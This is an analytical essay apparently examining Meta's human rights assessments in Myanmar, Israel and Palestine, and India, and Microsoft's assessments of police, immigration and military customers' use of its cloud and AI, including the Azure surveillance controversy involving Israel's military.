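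Meta dropped a recommendation to measure how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources and other priorities. BSR had found in 2022 that Meta could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased during the fighting, and without such a measure the company will probably face the same problem in the next war. Meta also stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for penalties. The unfinished recommendation is for Meta to publish how often governments, including Israel's, ask it to use its own rules to remove legal posts. Meta committed to this in 2022 and still had no date for it in 2025.

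BSR found that people who had not appealed against mistaken removals still had the resulting strikes on their accounts, but it did not recommend that Meta find and cancel those strikes. Doing so would have been an easy form of remedy for a harm that Meta itself had caused.

The war that began in October 2023 put much greater strain on the new systems. Paul (2024) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Meta had a system for evaluating its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew. If so, Meta would have had trouble showing that its Hebrew moderation worked, even though it had a Hebrew classifier. In October 2024, shortly before Meta launched its dialect system, twelve civil society organisations complained in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) that the company was still removing too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew.

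### India

India is Facebook's largest market, and critics had accused the company of tolerating hate speech there to protect its business. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023) wrote that a Facebook executive had argued against punishing a politician because doing so would hurt the company in India. It added that Meta's classifiers and moderators struggled with many of the country's 22 official languages.

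In late 2019, Meta commissioned Foley Hoag to carry out an HRIA of Facebook in India. The firm interviewed 40 academics, journalists and civil society members, and stopped collecting material in June 2021. In January 2022, campaigners demanded the unpublished results in an open letter, APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022). The letter cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta's human rights team had taken steps that could look like an attempt to narrow the study. Meta replied that it looked forward to the finished assessment. Without the assessment or the contract, outsiders can't tell whether the scope changed.

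That July, Meta devoted about four pages of its first annual human rights report to India. The Free Press Journal's *Facebook parent company Meta exposed to human rights risks* quotes the central finding, that Meta's platforms could be "connected to salient human rights risks caused by third parties". These risks included hatred that incites hostility and restrictions on free expression. The wording blames users and other outsiders, much as the Myanmar report did. Meta also disclosed that the assessors had reached no conclusion on whether its moderation in India was biased, one of the main accusations against it.

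Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the pages contained none of Foley Hoag's recommendations, no meaningful analysis of moderation or of the systems that amplify posts, and no commitment to change anything in response. Critics disagree about what Meta released. The investors called it a summary, while ARTICLE 19's *Meta* said that the company had published neither the assessment nor a summary.

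Access Now's *Meta Human Rights* accused Meta of showing contempt for the people who had taken part. The group also argued that Meta had disclosed less than Principle 21 of the UNGPs calls for. This is a good argument even though the principle does not require full publication, because nobody can judge whether Meta responded adequately to Foley Hoag's advice without knowing what the advice was.

In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from Meta to allegations about deflecting accountability* (2022), Meta defended itself by saying that no other technology company had released insights and actions from due diligence on a country, that it had followed guidance on the UNGPs, and that its disclosure gave "rich detail" on the risks and on what it was doing about them. But a comparison with other companies does not explain why Meta published so much less about India than about Myanmar.

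Safety may be part of the explanation. Under Principle 21, disclosures also should not endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality. Facebook has employees in India whom officials could pressure, but it had no staff in Myanmar. That risk might justify removing names and sensitive passages, but it is a weak reason for withholding every recommendation.

### What Meta chooses to publish

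| | Myanmar | Israel and Palestine | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | BSR | BSR | Foley Hoag |
| What the public can read | The full report | BSR's summary of its findings | Meta's account, about four pages |
| Assessor's recommendations | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Meta's response | A blog post on the main areas | A reply to each recommendation and three updates | General steps, not tied to recommendations |

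The Israel and Palestine review has been the most useful for holding Meta to account, although it is much shorter than the Myanmar report. With its numbered recommendations and Meta's replies, readers can see which promises the company kept and which it abandoned. The Oversight Board probably helped by publicly asking for the review to be published as well as conducted. Campaigners in India asked for the same openness, but no such body supported them.

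Ranking Digital Rights, which grades technology companies on how they treat users' rights, criticises Meta more broadly for publishing assessments of countries and of encryption while being less open about matters fundamental to how it operates. Amnesty International's *The Human Rights Report makes no mention of the root cause* (2022) similarly criticises Meta's first annual report for leaving out the ranking algorithms, which Amnesty considers the main danger. Meta defended its India disclosure by saying that it had released more than its competitors, but this does not answer the criticism, because a company can publish a great deal about individual countries and still say little about the software it uses in all of them.

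Meta continues to publish annual human rights reports. The edition for 2024, Meta (2025), covers crises in Sudan, the Middle East, Bangladesh and Georgia. The next edition, Meta (2026), is still based on a 2022 company-wide assessment of human rights risks, conducted the year before Meta launched its AI assistant.

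## Microsoft's assessments and its customers' use of cloud and AI

Google could vet the customers for its celebrity tool one by one because the tool had a single narrow use. Microsoft sells general-purpose computing to police forces, immigration agencies and armies, and often cannot see what they do with it. If a customer uses the technology to harm people, an assessor has to judge how closely Microsoft is involved and how much influence it has over the customer.

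### Three sources of leverage

Microsoft's *Human Rights* report for the 2018 fiscal year announced that the company had finished an HRIA of AI. Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report* (2025) says the assessment laid the foundation for the responsible-AI programme the company set up a year later.

The people consulted for the 2018 study said three things can increase a supplier's leverage: customisation, a lack of easy substitutes and a continuing relationship. A company that tailors a system to one police force learns what the force wants it for and can build in limits. If the force could easily buy an equivalent elsewhere, threatening to withdraw the system gives the company little leverage. A company that maintains the system for years also has regular chances to ask questions, while one that sells a finished product may hear nothing more about it after the sale.

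Microsoft acknowledged that leverage cannot guarantee good behaviour. It also noted that the cause of a harm may be hard to trace, because the fault could lie in the algorithm, the data or the customer's use of the system.

Customisation gives the supplier more power to prevent harm, but it also involves the supplier more closely in any harm that occurs, which makes it more likely to owe remedy. A cautious company therefore has some reason to avoid working closely with its riskiest customers.

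### The assessment of police and immigration work

In June 2021 a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed the shareholder resolution that led to Foley Hoag's assessment. The investors behind it were worried about Microsoft's contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the New York police and the Department of Defense. They asked for an independent study of Microsoft's government work and its effects, particularly on Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. The non-profit Open MIC, which helped to develop the resolution, later criticised the assessment in *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*.

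Foley Hoag carried out the assessment from March 2022 to April 2023, and Microsoft published the report that June. The assessors interviewed more than 50 people, including eleven senior Microsoft executives and representatives of 35 outside organisations, and spent three days at the company's headquarters. The outside interviewees were mainly advocates, investors, academics and lawyers, and the three people who gave the government's view were former officials. As in BSR's encryption study, organisations spoke on behalf of the rightsholders. Smith and colleagues do not describe any interviews with people whom the police had wrongly stopped or immigration officers had detained.

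The investors had explicitly asked for a review of military contracts, but Microsoft argued that including them would make the study too broad to cover its main subject properly. Foley Hoag discussed the exclusion with about twenty campaigners, many of whom were disappointed. Some warned that military and civilian uses of the technology were intertwined.

The assessors did not review specific contracts with civilian agencies either. They said that the contracts held confidential information and that there were too many of them, each with its own terms. These are reasons not to read every contract, but a sample would have helped. Contracts can show how far Microsoft tailors a product and what support it promises afterwards, two of the three things its leverage depends on.

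### Azure and the apps that run on it

Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rent storage, computing power and ready-made AI tools, and build their own applications with them. ICE and the border agency license Azure, and Microsoft also supports "fusion centers", where federal and local agencies share intelligence.

Microsoft described the platform to the assessors as "inert", like the materials a city buys to build a bridge. Most of the campaigners replied that agencies could not carry out some abuses as effectively without Microsoft's technology.

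Foley Hoag concluded that if an agency only licenses Azure, Microsoft is at most directly linked to any resulting harm. The argument for a link was that these tools give agencies powers they could not have developed themselves. The argument against was that a supplier of building materials does not control whether the customer builds a warehouse or a detention camp. Smith and colleagues left the question open and advised Microsoft to reduce the harm whatever its formal responsibility. The advice is sensible because a directly linked company would have to do much the same. But it makes reducing harm a best practice rather than a duty, and Microsoft can abandon a best practice more easily.

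The assessors also argued that Microsoft should stay in the market because a competitor less concerned about human rights might replace it. But the 2018 study's reasoning implies that an easily replaced supplier has little leverage. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that leaving would achieve little than that staying would achieve much.

Foley Hoag also declined to assign a level of responsibility for other developers' apps, reasoning that those developers work independently of Microsoft. But one of its own examples, Coptivity, does not fit this description well. Staff of the San Diego County Sheriff's Department created this voice assistant for patrol officers through a Microsoft "HackFest" in 2018, and Microsoft then promoted it in a blog post and a video. Officers can ask it about a driver's criminal and mental health background.

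### The surveillance system in New York

Microsoft was much more involved in the Domain Awareness System, which it developed with the New York police in 2012, originally for counterterrorism. The system combines live camera feeds, licence-plate readings, gunshot alerts, emergency calls and arrest records. Microsoft called it "tailor made", planned to sell it to other forces and agreed to give the New York police 30% of the revenue from those sales.

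Smith and colleagues found that Microsoft would be directly linked to any systemic abuses that such a system enabled. They did not think Microsoft had contributed to any such abuses, but added that "the question is a close one".

The assessors reached this view by comparing the New York system with two examples from the UN's interpretive guide to the UNGPs. In the first, a company may contribute to harm if it builds and maintains a detention camp where guards allegedly mistreat inmates. In the second, a lender may be directly linked to harm if a borrower evicts communities in breach of standards the two had agreed on. The assessors thought the system was closer to the loan because it had a legitimate purpose.

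The comparison is weak. Money is an extremely generic product, while Microsoft made this system for one customer. The detention camp in the UN's example could also have had a legitimate purpose, since the harm lay in how the guards treated the inmates. The lender had set standards that the borrower broke, whereas Foley Hoag found nothing in Microsoft's terms that specifically required customers to respect human rights, though the terms did contain a general ban on violating "the rights of others".

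The classification has practical consequences because Microsoft's policy, *Respect and promote human rights*, promises access to remedy where the company "may have caused or contributed" to harm. Read literally, "may have" could cover a case that the company's own assessors considered borderline.

### What Foley Hoag recommended

Foley Hoag suggested that Microsoft consider helping to remedy actual harms when its consultants had helped develop a product for police or immigration agencies and Microsoft's responsibility was unclear, for example by funding racial justice projects in the affected communities. The firm also recommended that Microsoft cite its human rights statement in government contracts, train high-risk agencies before supplying them, oversee outside app developers, open a channel for civil society groups to report problems, and consider assessing its relationships with military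 agencies.

These recommendations are hard to enforce. All but two of the 23 are only to "consider" something, so Microsoft could follow most of them without changing anything. Open MIC asked the company to publish a timetable and report its progress, much as Meta did after the Israel and Palestine review.

At least one later change closely matches a recommendation. Foley Hoag had proposed adding human rights options to the online form that employees use to report ethical concerns, including those about how a product is designed or used. In autumn 2025 Microsoft added a section to its reporting portal where employees can report concerns about the development and deployment of its technology, anonymously if they wish. But Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes this as part of the response to the controversy over Israel and does not mention Foley Hoag,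 so the assessment may have had little to do with the change. The responsible AI chapter of the 2025 transparency report credits the 2018 study and discusses a newer one on generative AI, but it also omits the 2023 assessment.

### Would the UN's technology guidance change the verdict?

Open MIC supported the recommendations but objected to the reasoning. Its main complaint was that Foley Hoag had cited nothing from the B-Tech Project, through which the UN human rights office has been explaining since 2019 how the UNGPs apply to technology companies. B-Tech offers three factors, among others, for judging whether a company has contributed to harm by its users:

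- how far the company's decisions facilitated or enabled the harm;
- how far its design, promotion and marketing gave users an incentive to cause the harm;
- whether it knew, or should have known, about the risk and failed to act.

The missing citation matters less than Open MIC suggests, because Foley Hoag quoted a very similar test from Ruggie, based on how far a company had enabled, encouraged or motivated a harm, whether it could have known, and how good its precautions were. But the assessors misapplied this test to New York. They reasoned that Microsoft had not encouraged or motivated abuses, and they treated the possibility that it had enabled them as grounds only for a direct link, although enabling a harm counts towards contribution under both tests.

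The first B-Tech factor therefore points to contribution in the New York case, because Microsoft worked with the police to put live cameras and scattered records in one place, which makes it easier to watch a neighbourhood or follow a person. The second factor points away from contribution, because the partners presented the system as protection against terrorism and crime, and Foley Hoag found no sign that Microsoft encouraged discriminatory use. The revenue agreement rewarded the police for sales to other forces, not for discriminatory use.

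The third factor would probably decide the case. Smith and colleagues wrote that Microsoft knows that abuses in policing are systematic and severe, and that technology could facilitate them. Microsoft pointed to the police department's own policy against racial profiling as a safeguard, but the document it cited dates from April 2021, nine years after the partners announced the system. None of the groups Foley Hoag interviewed said that Microsoft had asked for their views while developing the product.

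If Microsoft took no serious precautions of its own, the B-Tech factors favour a finding that it contributed to any discriminatory surveillance that followed. It would then owe remedy to the people harmed. If it did build in effective limits, it is easier to defend the view that Microsoft was "directly linked" to the harm. The contract might have helped to settle which description applies, but it was outside the scope of the assessment.

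Open MIC's case is weaker for ordinary Azure licences. It quotes B-Tech's statement that a technology company can cause, contribute to or be directly linked to harm by its users, but that statement only describes what is possible. Foley Hoag had also applied the words "at most" only to cases where Microsoft did nothing beyond licensing the platform.

### Israel's military and the excluded subject

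Two years after Foley Hoag suggested a study of military customers, Microsoft investigated one under public pressure. Employees and others had raised concerns about media reports that Israel's military was using the company's technology to harm civilians in Gaza. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to help establish the facts. The reviewers, who interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

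On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, this time by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. By 25 September Covington had found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled these storage and AI services.

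The blind spots that Microsoft admitted in May do not explain why the first review missed this, because the storage was on Microsoft's own cloud and Covington found the evidence in Microsoft's own business data. Perhaps the first reviewers did not know where to look until journalists published precise allegations. If so, Microsoft's checks depended on outsiders to find the problem first.

Both reviews were investigations, not HRIAs. Lawyers directed Covington's inquiry, which examined specific allegations about one customer. An HRIA would also have ranked the harms by severity, consulted Palestinians or people who could speak for them, and judged whether Microsoft had contributed to the surveillance. In its final summary of the inquiry, published in June 2026, Microsoft reports none of these steps and does not discuss remedy for the people whose calls the unit allegedly recorded.

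The inquiry also did not examine customer content. Microsoft cited its customers' privacy as the reason neither its staff nor Covington opened the ministry's files. This is a serious reason, because a cloud provider that searched its customers' data whenever someone accused them of wrongdoing would endanger many innocent people. But not opening the files limited what Covington could establish, because business data can show that a customer bought storage and AI services, but not whose calls were in the files or what the military did with them.

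Disabling the services was a stronger use of leverage than any of Foley Hoag's specific recommendations, which were mostly for training and consultation. It also illustrated substitutability, because the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, according to press reports that Microsoft cites. Microsoft probably ended its own involvement without stopping the surveillance. It still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

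The June 2026 summary sets out five follow-up steps:

1. Strengthen the reviews that Microsoft carries out before it signs national security contracts.
2. Review how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Check periodically whether its policies still fit when a project or a political situation changes.
4. Give employees more guidance on acceptable use and on when to raise a question with specialists.
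5. Give employees more ways to report concerns, including the new section of the portal.

The first and third steps address a weakness, since a contract that looks harmless when Microsoft signs it may become dangerous when a war begins. The second may also matter if clearances restrict what local staff can tell their colleagues, although Microsoft does not say this happened. The reporting channel was already open when the summary appeared, but most of the other work was still under way. None of the five steps commits Microsoft to an HRIA of its military business.

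Shareholders had asked for a wider review before *The Guardian* published its report. *Risky Business* (2025), a briefing for investors, states that 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in shares filed a proposal on 1 July 2025. They wanted Microsoft to report on how well its due diligence detects misuse of its AI and cloud services by customers such as armies. In 2021 Microsoft had avoided a vote by agreeing to an assessment, but the 2025 proposal went to the annual meeting that December, where it failed with 26.34% of the vote. The filers owned only a tiny fraction of the company, so most of that support came from other shareholders.

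### Generative AI

Microsoft commissioned another HRIA in 2024, on how it develops and deploys generative AI, and published an executive summary in 2025. It commissioned a separate study of human rights risks across the company about the same time. Microsoft says the two assessments confirmed that its policies address its most serious risks. They also helped it see where to strengthen governance, expand specialised training and consult more with outsiders.

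These conclusions are very general. The transparency report describes many AI safeguards, such as restrictions on who may use face recognition and a special review of systems whose foreseeable misuse could undermine human rights. But it does not connect any safeguard to a finding of the generative AI assessment, so readers cannot tell from the report what the assessment changed.

BSR's industry-wide study of the same technology, *Human Rights Across the Generative AI Value Chain* (Hoh, Nigam and colleagues, 2025), combines a human rights assessment of the sector with guides for people who work on responsible AI. Such a study can help a company decide which risks to look for, but it cannot show whether that company's own contracts and safeguards deal with them. In Microsoft's case, the most serious problems arose from what particular customers did.
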